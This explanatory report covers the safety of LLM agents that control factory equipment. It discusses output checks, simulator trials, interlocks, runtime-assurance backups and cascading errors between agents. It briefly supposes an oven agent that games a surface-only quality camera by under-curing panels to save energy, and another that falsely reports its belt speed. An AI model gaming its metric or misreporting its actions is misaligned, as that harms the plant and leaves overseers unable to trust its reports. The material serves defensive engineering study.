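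Suppose the oven agent's goal is to minimize energy use within the permitted limits. It lowers the temperature to 170 °C, where the oven loses about 6% less heat but, by the rough rule above, the resin hardens at half its normal speed. The panels are weak inside, but if the plant judges quality with a camera that captures only the surface, the rejection rate does not change and the agent's score improves.

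Misspecified goals can be worse than random mistakes because they push the agent in one direction. An occasional poor choice of temperature may fall anywhere in the permitted range, but an agent optimising to save energy will choose the coldest setting and stay there. The machine then routinely runs at a limit that engineers meant as an outer boundary.

LLM agents have an advantage here over reinforcement learning controllers, which are guided only by a numerical score. An LLM may have learned in training that composite panels have to cure fully, even if its prompt mentions only energy, but whether it will act on that knowledge is less certain. The plant is better off stating the requirement and checking that it is met, for example by testing the hardness of a few panels from each batch.

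### Replies at the wrong speed

A correct command may come too late. If an agent takes three seconds to reply, a robot arm moving at one metre a second travels three metres in that time, so the agent cannot be relied on to stop it before it hits someone. The same delay doesn't matter for the oven belt, which moves only 1.5 centimetres in three seconds.

*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) points out that delays of even milliseconds can matter in time-critical industrial systems. In one example, an AI model inspects images of products on a line. If the line moves faster than the model can process the images, the plant may skip some inspections and let defective products through, even though none of the model's answers is wrong.

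Agents can also act too quickly for a slow process. Suppose panels are coming out of the oven slightly soft, and the agent checks the cure records every ten minutes. At noon it raises the temperature from 180 to 181 °C. The panels leaving at 12:10 spent 50 of their 60 minutes at the old setting, so they are still soft, and the agent adds another degree. It does the same at 12:20, 12:30 and 12:40, which takes the oven to 185 °C. The first panel to spend all 60 minutes at 181 °C or above does not come out until 13:00, so the agent has made five corrections before it can see the full effect of the first, even though each change was small and each setting was permitted.

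A conventional controller avoids this if engineers tune it to the delay in the process. An LLM agent needs information about the delay, from its prompt or a description of the oven, and has to wait accordingly. In the Korean experiment, the program that screened commands enforced a waiting time, so the plant did not rely on the agent to wait.

### How agents have done in tests

Joo and Kim's experiment gives the clearest figures for an LLM agent writing setpoints on real equipment. The agents succeeded in 12 of 14 runs, and both failures were among the six runs in which they had to warm the chamber. This is encouraging for a first test, but 14 runs are far too few to show that dangerous commands are rare.

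In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) connected LLM agents to a digital twin, a simulation of the plant. The agents continuously interpreted the state of the process and chose control actions, including responses to unexpected faults. Their corrective actions were effective on a mixing module, a small section of a process plant.

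That result is consistent with the one from RISE. An equipment fault usually changes the readings, which gives the agent evidence to diagnose, whereas a drifting sensor makes the readings themselves wrong. A digital twin helps with equipment faults because the agent can simulate an action and see whether it makes things worse. If the simulation starts from a false reading, however, the simulated plant will not match the real one. The twin may still expose a bad sensor if someone compares its predictions with several independent measurements.

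Another approach is to have a second agent check the first one's decisions. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, Vyas and Mercangöz propose three agents for chemical plants: an operator that proposes an action, a validator that reviews it, and a reprompter that prompts a new attempt. This could catch an invented fact or a careless calculation. It would do little about a drifting sensor if the operator and the validator read the same value, because the proposed command would look correct to both.

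Reinforcement learning controllers have a much stronger record, including more than four years of routine production at ENEOS Materials. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, engineers tested the controllers in simulation against many kinds of disturbance and examined how they behaved near their operating limits, according to Engineer Live. Operators there report that the process is more stable as outside conditions change. The success of these controllers is not evidence that an LLM agent would notice a faulty sensor or understand an unfamiliar instruction.

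All simulated results need some caution because a simulation never matches reality perfectly. Chigullapally and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that works flawlessly in simulation but misjudges its grip on the factory floor. A simulator contains the faults its designers thought of, so a good score may mean only that the agent handles those. A bad score is harder to dismiss, because an agent that misses a drifting sensor in a tidy simulated kiln is unlikely to do better in a real one with dust, repairs and old labels.

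Testing PLC code poses a different problem, because a wrong command can go unnoticed in a program for months. Suppose an agent rewrites the oven program so that the heaters may run whenever the PLC has told the fan to start. The old program required a signal that the fan was turning. Both versions compile and work in every ordinary test, since the fan normally turns when the PLC starts it. But if the fan's drive belt snaps, the new program lets the heaters keep running without moving air, and parts of the oven overheat.

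A test can find this error only if it includes a fan that receives the command and does not turn. Success rates for code generation are therefore easy to misread. The share of programs that compile is the easiest figure to collect but the least informative about safety. The share that completes a normal production sequence is more informative, but a program with the fan error would pass that test too. Engineers can use the STPA table to choose the missing tests, which would create the circumstances that make each command unsafe.

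### Would better models solve the problem?

Better models should reduce several of these errors. When an agent invents a setpoint change, or confuses two units that are both written in its prompt, it has ignored information it had. Supporters of LLM control also argue that a language model can reason about rare faults missing from a controller's training, because it can combine sensor values with maintenance logs and general engineering knowledge. A more capable model should do this better. For instance, it might connect a 6% rise in heater power with brittle panels and suggest that the temperature sensor is wrong.

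An agent cannot distinguish two situations that give it the same inputs. Suppose an oven is at 180 °C in one case and 190 °C in the other, but the agent's inputs are identical. The agent has no basis for choosing different commands. If the right command at one temperature is dangerous at the other, the agent needs another measurement, because better reasoning cannot reliably identify the right command.

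An agent with good judgement may partly avoid this problem by recognising that its information is insufficient. It could then ask an operator to measure the oven with a separate thermometer, or choose a setting that is safe in both cases, if one exists. But almost any normal reading could come from a faulty sensor, and an agent that asked for a manual check every hour would soon be more trouble than it was worth.

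The RISE result does not show which kind of failure occurred. A better model might have found the fault if the agents could also see the kiln's power use, the weight of the timber or a second humidity reading. No model could have been expected to find it if the agents had only the drifting sensor and other readings consistent with it. etn.se does not report which other readings were available. Researchers could test which explanation is right by repeating the experiment with and without a second sensor. If the agents still missed the drift when the sensors disagreed, their reasoning would be at fault.

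The most useful improvement a plant owner can make may therefore be a cheap change to the machine. A second temperature sensor in the oven would show when one of the two is wrong, and a third would usually show which. The extra sensors would help the operator as well as the model, whether the model is modest or advanced.

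## The limits that stand between an agent's command and the machine

Even an agent with good sensors will sometimes give a dangerous command, so a plant needs barriers between the agent and the machine. A command meets five barriers in this order: restricted write access, a command check, a trial in a simulator, the interlocks in the PLC, and the safety instrumented system. The plant adds the first three because of the agent, while the last two protect the machine from any bad command, including an operator's.

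### Restricted write access

The simplest barrier is to withhold a tool from the agent. The oven agent has no tool for starting the loading robot, so neither a misread sensor nor a hidden instruction can lead it to start the robot, provided it has no other route to the robot over the plant's network.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) restricted LLM agents in this way in a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone in a heated reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The agents could adjust eight setpoints, change the feed rate, start standby pumps or request a few extra operations such as emergency cooling. They could not retune a controller, move a trip limit or override the protective logic.

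An agent can still do damage with a tool it is permitted to use. In one simulated fault, a drum that collects liquid from the column began to leak. An agent lowered the setpoint for the drum's level, so the controls drew liquid out even faster. The plant shut down about 23 minutes into the simulation, compared with about 46 minutes with no agent.

Tight restrictions also rule out some useful actions. In four of the 20 fault scenarios, the column's condenser lost cooling, and the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but otherwise the agent could do little except call for help.

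An agent's access can vary with conditions. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for judging the actions that industrial LLMs propose. Under it, an agent can lose authority when the evidence is poor or the plant is behaving abnormally, but it cannot gain authority by claiming to need more. For example, the oven agent might lose write access whenever two temperature sensors disagree by more than 3 °C.

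### The command check

The simplest command check compares a value with a fixed range. Adding a limit on the rate of change stops an agent from making a series of small, permitted changes too quickly. Joo and Kim used limits of this kind on their air-drying plant. If the oven's check allowed a rise of 2 °C an hour, it would have blocked the third of the five corrections that the impatient agent made between 12:00 and 12:40. The limit also slows the response to real trouble. If the oven did need to go from 180 to 185 °C, the agent would take two hours to get it there.

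Safety checks on an agent's commands have to run outside the model. *APEXA* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM operates equipment at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for research. Before any motor moves, fixed software checks the limit switches, the permitted positions, the size of the move, its speed and how long the motor will run. These checks run on the server that commands the motors, so nothing in the model's output or prompt can switch them off. The developers tested them with four LLMs from three companies to confirm that they worked the same way with each.

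Limits on range and rate are not enough when the right answer depends on what the machine is doing. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is acceptable when the safety light curtain is clear but dangerous when someone has broken the beam. Software that receives only the command cannot reliably get both cases right.

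The researchers tested four language models on 15 such pairs of cases. Without the machine's state, none of the models could reliably tell the cases apart, even with the safety rules. One model allowed everything, and another refused everything. When given the state, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. A conventional program that applied the rules got all 15. That was partly guaranteed, because the same rules supplied the correct answers, but it shows that the information was sufficient. The models were fairly small, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the state.

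A check that reads the machine's state needs correct rules. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a way to turn written laboratory rules into software that monitors a robot. For example, the software blocks a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach) and release chlorine gas. It can only prevent hazards that someone has written down.

The state can also change between the check and the action. A light curtain may be clear when the check reads it, and someone may reach through half a second later. The check could refuse any command whose data has changed, but it would then block harmless commands for reasons such as the room warming by a tenth of a degree. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measures how often guards on computing agents make this mistake. For the light curtain, it is safer for the PLC to test the beam again as the machine starts.

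### A trial in a simulator

A simulator can reveal consequences that are hard to express as a rule. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes how software copies the plant's current state into a digital twin, applies the proposed action and runs the simulation forward. The software accepts the action only if, for example, the simulated plant reaches a safe state soon enough and stays there. Gill and colleagues used a digital twin this way on their mixing module.

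Vyas and Mercangöz also tested proposals by simulating the next 30 minutes. When the drum leaked, reducing the feed and letting the top of the column run warmer gave better results in the simulation. These changes kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

Simulations can also catch changes that are safe but unhelpful. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), an LLM proposes changes to the controller of a machine that unwinds a flexible material, processes it and winds it up again. The framework tests each change in simulation before it reaches the hardware, and rejects it if it exceeds limits on value or rate, or if it makes the control worse.

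A simulation misses anything that happens after it ends. A 30-minute simulation of the curing oven would be too short to test a lower temperature, because each panel spends an hour inside. Imperfect models and false readings usually cause problems too. Vyas and Mercangöz avoided these by giving the simulator an exact copy of their simulated plant, including its true state, which no real plant can provide.

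The trial also takes time. The agent, using the small model GPT-5 nano, took an average of 21 seconds per decision without the simulator and 167 seconds with it. The researchers paused the plant while the agent worked, but a real plant would keep running. In their fastest scenario, a pump failure led to a shutdown in about seven minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm the same kind of failure. Detection and one average decision with the simulator would therefore take nearly five of the seven minutes. *From Detection to Action* (2026) sets a time limit, and the safety system takes over if the agents have not found a safe plan by then.

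### Interlocks and the safety instrumented system

An interlock keeps working after the command has gone through. The PLC tests the condition in every cycle, so it can stop the machine with negligible delay when someone breaks the light curtain, even if the beam was clear during the command check. Interlocks cause some unnecessary stops, such as when the sensor on the oven's fan fails and the PLC switches off the heaters although the fan is turning. They also don't protect against hazards their designers did not think of, and an agent that can rewrite the PLC's program can remove them.

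The safety instrumented system is the last barrier. In *OperAItor*, it consists of 11 protective functions, six of which shut down the whole plant. These functions use the true conditions in the simulated process, so a fault that makes the ordinary pressure reading 1.2 bar too low does not affect them.

A correct safety command works only if the equipment can carry it out. In another of the simulated faults, the valve that releases hydrogen from the reactor can open only to 20%, even when the safety system commands it to open fully. At the curing oven, the equivalent would be a heater switch that has welded shut.

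The safety system also does not protect the product. The oven's system does nothing below 210 °C, so an agent could ruin every panel without triggering it. When the system trips, the plant loses production. Vyas and Mercangöz assumed an illustrative cost of $20,000 for each stop, including $15,000 for restarting. Losses like these are why a plant would want an earlier barrier to catch the problem.

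### Handing control to a simpler controller

In runtime assurance, a simple controller takes over when a complex one brings the system too close to a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

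The complex controller in that case was a person, but it could also be a neural network or an LLM agent. A monitor tracks the state of the system and the controller's commands. The commands pass through unchanged as long as the system can still be brought back to safety. Otherwise, the backup replaces or modifies them.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour, that has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish between the states that satisfy the safety rule and the smaller set from which the backup can keep satisfying it. For a car that can brake at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from the wall, the highest safe speed is √(2*ad*). If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and is 10 metres from the wall, that speed is 10 metres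 per second.

The same reasoning applies to the oven. Suppose that panels are damaged above 195 °C, and that the heaters stay hot for a while after the power is cut, so a temperature rising at *r* degrees a minute will climb another 2*r* degrees. The backup must therefore cut the power when the current temperature plus 2*r* reaches 195 °C. That happens at 189 °C if the temperature is rising at 3 °C a minute, and at 194 °C if it is rising at half a degree a minute. A fixed threshold of 192 °C would be too late in the first case and needlessly early in the second.

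The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) describes as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. *S3A* puts the safety controller and the switching logic on a separate processor, so they can still protect the system if malware infects the main controller.

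Engineers normally verify the backup controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that step. This would help a plant whose best backup is hard to verify. For the oven, an ordinary program with a few known settings would be easier to trust.

Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the agent. If the agent gets control back as soon as the temperature is safe, it may repeat the same mistake, and control of the oven will keep switching between the agent and the backup. In what Hobbs and colleagues call a latched system, the backup stays in charge until a specified condition is met, which for the oven could be that an operator has looked into the cause.

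Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee runtime assurance offers no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model it is based on. The monitor also needs accurate measurements. If the temperature sensor in the oven example reads 10 °C too low, the backup will not act until the oven is 10 °C hotter than the intended trigger point.

### How much several layers reduce the risk

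Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will get past all of a plant's barriers. They multiply the number of dangerous events expected each year by the probability that each barrier fails.

Suppose that a drifted temperature sensor leads the oven agent to give one dangerous heating command a year. The command check misses 1 in 10 of these commands. The PLC has an interlock that should switch off an overheated oven, but it fails 1 time in 10. The safety system fails 5 times in 1,000. If all three barriers fail, the oven catches fire. These numbers are invented. Showing that a real barrier fails so rarely is a problem for certification.

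| What the barriers have in common | Calculation | Fires a year | Average time between fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| The check and interlock use the drifted sensor | 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.005 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| The safety system uses it too | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 1 year |

The failure rates of 1 in 10 are averages over all the occasions when a barrier has to act. In this example, the agent gives the dangerous command because the sensor is wrong. A barrier that uses the same sensor cannot detect the danger, so it may let the command through even if its software works perfectly. Three barriers that rely on one sensor can therefore make a plant no safer than it would be with none.

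Barriers with separate sensors can still fail together. Suppose the safety system has its own sensor, but a technician calibrates both sensors with the same faulty instrument in 1% of cases. In those cases, all three barriers fail. In the other 99%, the safety system fails 5 times in 1,000, as before. The rate becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.015 fires a year, which is three times the rate without the shared mistake. To find such links, engineers need to trace each barrier back to its sensors, power supply, computer and maintenance.

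Language models can share weaknesses too. In one setup that Vyas and Mercangöz tested, a second call to the same LLM reviewed each proposal. They point out that the two calls may make the same errors. Multiplying their individual failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

Repeated attempts also complicate the calculation. Vyas and Mercangöz let the agent make up to four proposals for each decision, with feedback on why the previous one had failed. Retrying can help the agent find a good action, but it can also let a bad one through. If each bad proposal had an independent 1 in 10 chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four would pass would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A fixed check would reject the same command every time, but a slightly different command might pass. The plant could limit the number of attempts or alert an operator after the second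 refusal.

### When stopping is not safe

Many machines are safest when stopped, but some, like the oven's belt, are not. A robot that loses power may drop what it is holding. Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup controller might fly it in a safe circle instead.

The reactor in *OperAItor* needs a more complicated response. Its reaction absorbs heat and the incoming feed helps keep the temperature down, so stopping everything when the pressure first gets too high would remove some of the cooling. At that first limit, the safety system turns off the heating and opens the vents but keeps the feed running. It cuts the feed to 40% and shuts down the plant only at a higher pressure.

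Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In most arrangements in *OperAItor*, the plant keeps its existing settings if the checks refuse all the agent's proposals. This prevents the agent from making things worse, but the original fault remains. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control, to set thresholds for when to do so, and to include the failure or removal of the AI in the plant's safety procedures. But a fallback program that immediately returned the oven's belt to normal speed would give any panels that need 70 minutes too little time, and manual control works only if the operators still know how to run the oven.

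### How barriers have performed in tests

*OperAItor* provides the most direct comparison of different checks, based on 500 simulations with four language models. The following table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop for two of the models. In the first column, the agent could make new decisions every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other columns, it acted when a fault appeared and again only after a new urgent alarm or pump failure.

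| Check on the agent's proposals | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, fewer decisions | Llama 3.2 3B, fewer decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and permitted range only | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same LLM | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulator trial | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulator trial | 6 | 7 | 9 |

All of these results are better than the 18 stops without an agent. The other two models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had seven or eight stops whichever check they used. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

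The improvement for Llama 3.2 3B, from 13 stops to 7, is harder to dismiss, but it may not have come from blocking bad commands. Without the rules, the model did nothing when a single pump failed, but with them it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The rules required it to fill in a structured record of its evidence and reasons, and the feedback may have led it to act. The researchers did not test these effects separately.

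Giving the models more information did not reliably help. In additional tests, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes proposed sending more liquid from the drum back to the column while the drum was draining, even though they had the relevant data. Both models are small compared with the leading systems of 2026, which might do better.

A useful check also has to let safe commands through. Taukoor and colleagues tested two general-purpose filters for harmful text on commands to industrial equipment. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands. Llama-Guard 3 flagged only 2, but it missed all 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock and 31 of the 35 that were out of range. Neither filter had information about the machine's state or limits, so the result mainly shows that these filters are unsuited to checking machine commands.

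Mistral Small 24B refused all 49 harmless commands when it was given only their text, but 18 when it was also given the equipment's rules. That would still be far too many for a working plant, where operators would soon be tempted to bypass the check.

A specialised filter did much better in a physics laboratory. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes software that checks programs for a trapped-ion experiment. The researchers tested it on 1,932 scripts written by an LLM. It approved every legitimate calibration script in the control set and blocked all the requests classed as unsafe or forbidden. It also approved some scripts at the edge of its intended scope. The researchers had deliberately left protection to the operator in some of these cases, but others revealed gaps they had not closed. The filter had the advantage of a narrow task,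 in which legitimate code looks quite different from an attack.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) explains that, for a fixed stream of commands, a guard can reduce the number of harmful commands it misses only so far before it has to block more harmless ones. In some cases, the only way to guarantee a low rate of misses is to block everything. Results on a fixed set of commands may also be misleading, because an agent can propose something else after a refusal. The simulations in *OperAItor* are more informative on this point because they include what the agent does next.

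### Safety decisions and control within limits

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because AI can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. They advise plants to limit unsupervised control by AI rather than ban it, and to test the AI away from production first.

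Kuntz (2026) argues in *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?* that generative AI should not control equipment or change settings that affect human safety, and that such actions need deterministic code that people can verify. Kuntz is an executive at Augmentir, which sells AI agents that assist factory workers, so this position also suits his company's products.

Supporters of control within limits argue that a plant does not have to verify the complex controller if it can verify the barrier around it. Hobbs and colleagues say this simplifies verification, and that engineers do not have to repeat it whenever the complex controller changes. That is especially attractive for an LLM agent, whose supplier may update the model several times a year. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex design for systems that include such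 models, partly because verifying the whole system is not yet feasible.

The two positions partly overlap. In a Simplex design, the language model might choose the oven's temperature, but conventional software would decide whether that temperature was safe. This would follow the official advice on safety decisions, though Kuntz would still object to the model controlling the oven. His rule avoids the risk that the barrier is wrong, but gives up the benefits of letting an agent respond to faults, which were substantial in the *OperAItor* simulations.

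Hobbs and colleagues do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. An agent that constantly pushes against its limits gives each barrier more chances to fail and also interrupts production more often. If the oven agent gave ten dangerous commands a year instead of one, every figure in the layer-of-protection calculation would be ten times higher.

Much therefore depends on whether engineers can prove the limits for a particular machine. The oven has two setpoints and a process that changes slowly, so they could probably define its safe states well enough. Doing so would be much harder for the chemical plant in *OperAItor*, whose model has 113 variables. Hobbs and colleagues say that methods for calculating safe states in advance generally do not scale to such complex systems and often exclude many states that are safe. Simulating the backup controller's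 response during operation is more practical, but the predictions can become less accurate further into the future.

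## Cascading failures: how one wrong action spreads through a plant

A wrong command from an AI agent can do most of its damage to machines the agent never touched. The failure spreads physically when a stopped machine deprives the next one of parts, and through data when scheduling, quality or maintenance agents reuse a false value. Several sites can also fail together because they all run the same model, even if no site affects another, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

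### The physical route: blocked and starved machines

Suppose panels from the curing oven go through five more stations, for trimming, drilling, sanding, painting and packing. The rack in front of each station can hold 24 minutes of production and is normally half full. At 10:00 an agent wrongly stops the sander for 30 minutes.

The drill keeps working until 10:12, when the rack in front of the sander is full. The painting station runs out of panels at the same time. Trimming and packing each have one more rack between them and the sander, so they keep running until 10:24. If we ignore the time panels take to move, all five stations restart at 10:30.

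| Station | Stops at | Minutes lost | Minutes lost if the sander stops again at once for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | 10:24 | 6 | 30 |
| Drilling | 10:12 | 18 | 30 |
| Sanding | 10:00 | 30 | 30 |
| Painting | 10:12 | 18 | 30 |
| Packing | 10:24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | | 78 | 150 |

The second stop is worse because the first one used up the buffers. The two racks just before the sander are now full and the two after it are empty, and they stay that way as long as every station runs at the same speed. If the sander ran 10% faster than its neighbours, it would need two hours to bring the racks on either side back to half full.

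The problem is harder at the oven, where the trimmer's six-minute stop left only six minutes of room in the exit rack. In the second stop, that rack fills after six minutes, and the belt must then stand still for the remaining 24 with an hour's worth of panels in the heat. Stopping the loading robot does not help, because the panels already inside still have to come out. To empty the oven safely, the plant would need room for 60 minutes of panels after it instead of 12.

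Long stoppages also affect other companies. At the end of August 2025, the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems to limit the damage from a cyberattack, and its UK factories stopped making cars. It began a phased restart on 8 October, more than five weeks later. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that assesses the cost of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company support its suppliers.

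No AI agent caused that shutdown, so it isn't evidence of how likely an agent is to cause one. But it shows that a stop can spread to suppliers once it outlasts every buffer. Even a supplier whose own machines work perfectly has to stop if its only customer for a part takes no deliveries for five weeks.

Suppliers can suffer even when no one stops production. In the Beer Game, a supply-chain management exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from one another in a chain. A small change in customer demand usually becomes a large swing in orders by the time it reaches the factory, which is known as the bullwhip effect. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that teams of identical LLM agents also produced the effect, although their orders varied much less than those of people in earlier studies. According to *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous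 AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), agents can also order differently from one run to the next even when demand and stock are exactly the same.

### The informational route: a false value that others reuse

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example from manufacturing. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent takes workers off other products, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouse space in three states. The later agents all do their jobs properly, but they use a number ten times too high.

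A true statement can have the same effect if another agent misunderstands it. In another of their examples, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is out of immediate danger but cannot yet carry a full load. An agent writing public announcements takes this to mean the fault is fixed and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

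Suppose the oven agent falsely reports that it slowed the belt to 0.25 metres a minute, and the report goes into a log that other agents read. A quality agent calculates that each panel was heated for 72 minutes, when it was actually heated for 60, and releases a batch that needed 70. A scheduling agent expects a sixth fewer panels and gives the packing crew other work. A maintenance agent underestimates the wear on the belt and postpones an inspection. Someone investigating the postponed inspection would have little reason to start with a log entry about curing time.

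Tracing such errors is hard in software too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of agent systems and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and its first symptom. In one part of the data, the median was five steps for facts an agent had invented and 8.5 for observations it had misread. The second figure comes from only ten cases, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, it would be a problem in factories, where agents would have many sensor readings to interpret.

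A branching model gives a rough idea of how far an error can spread. Suppose each wrong action triggers *R* more on average. The first action leads to *R* others, those lead to *R*², and so on, so the expected total is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …. If *R* is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − *R*), which is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

If three agents read every false value and each has a 30% chance of acting on it, *R* is 0.9. A check that catches half of these errors lowers *R* to 0.45 and the expected total number of wrong actions from 10 to 1.8. A small reduction in *R* therefore prevents the most wrong actions when *R* is close to 1. Most cascades are shorter than the average suggests, though. Without the check, about a third stop at the first action and more than half end after three or fewer, but a few much longer ones raise the average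 to 10.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- A plant has a limited number of agents and machines, so no cascade can grow for ever.
- A postponed inspection and an overheated oven both count as one wrong action.
- There is no clock, so the model cannot show whether anyone would have time to step in.
- *R* stays the same throughout, but an agent may be more likely to believe a false value after two other agents have repeated it.

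*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a false claim spreads among agents, taking into account which agents read which. The claim begins to grow when *βρ* is greater than *δ*. Here *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent it reads, and *δ* is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round. The spectral radius of the network, *ρ*, measures how strongly the agents feed information back to one another. For four agents that all read each other, *ρ* is 3, so if *β* is 0.1, the claim grows unless each agent has at least a 30% chance of dropping it every round.

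This condition can understate the risk. In a one-way chain, *ρ* is zero because nothing feeds back, but a false value can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues regard their measure as a rough aid for early analysis, not a guarantee.

### Common cause: many sites, one model

Suppose a company has ten plants, each with a 1% chance of a serious agent error on any given day. If the errors are independent, two or more plants have one on the same day on about 0.4% of days. If all the errors come from a flaw in a model that the plants share, all ten fail together on 1% of days. Either way, the company loses an average of one plant-day every ten days. But ten plants that fail together need the same technicians and spare parts at the same time, and none of them can take over another's orders.

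A shared model also makes agreement between agents less informative. Reid and colleagues imagine a bank with five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model. When criminals find a pattern that the model misclassifies, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Similarly, a factory's quality and maintenance agents could both misread the same chart if they were built on the same model.

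### What experiments have found

In most experiments on errors that spread between agents, researchers plant a mistake in a team of LLM agents and track where it goes.

Xie and colleagues tested six widely used frameworks for building teams of AI agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it, including in some teams where an agent was assigned to review the others' work. The spread of an error depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the rest, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a subordinate agent had an infection rate of 9.7% in the first and 15.9% in the second.

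*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also found that team structure mattered. It compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with tasks that included web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. Agents that worked without communicating amplified errors in their working steps 17.2 times as much as a single agent did, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times as much.

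The figure of 17.2 is not a value of *R*, and it does not mean that the final results had 17 times as many errors. The isolated agents succeeded in 37% of tasks, compared with 47% for a single agent and 46% for the centrally coordinated teams. Once Kim and colleagues took other factors into account, error amplification did not significantly predict how well a team did. These results suggest that a coordinator that checks the work catches many mistakes, but the team may do no better than one agent.

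An error that reaches every agent at once is much worse than one that starts with a single agent. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents questions whose answers required facts from several documents, using three models and six team structures. When all the agents received a factual error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. This is a common-cause failure on a small scale, although the shared cause was a bad input, not a flaw in the model.

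How well a team of agents recovers from an error depends on what information the later agents receive. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split maths problems into four stages and put a wrong result into the first. When each later stage received only the previous stage's message, Qwen3-14B kept 37% of the accuracy it had without the fault. It kept 69% when the later stages also received the original problem. Nearly all the benefit came from giving the problem to the stage immediately after the fault. Two other models gave similar results, but the fault did not detectably reduce the fourth model's accuracy.

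Some evidence is more favourable to LLM agents. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that they coped better than traditional software agents when a network contained unreliable members, in every layout tested. The tests involved reasoning problems and judgements about safety.

None of these experiments on spreading errors involved a physical process, so their rates do not apply to a factory. Errors might spread less in a plant because a soft panel is physical evidence against a false cure record, and a text-only team has no such evidence. They might also spread further because the panel comes out an hour later, after other agents have acted on the record. The experiments that involve machines or simulated plants test how agents deal with equipment faults, not how a mistake passes from one agent to the next.

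### Ways to contain a spreading failure

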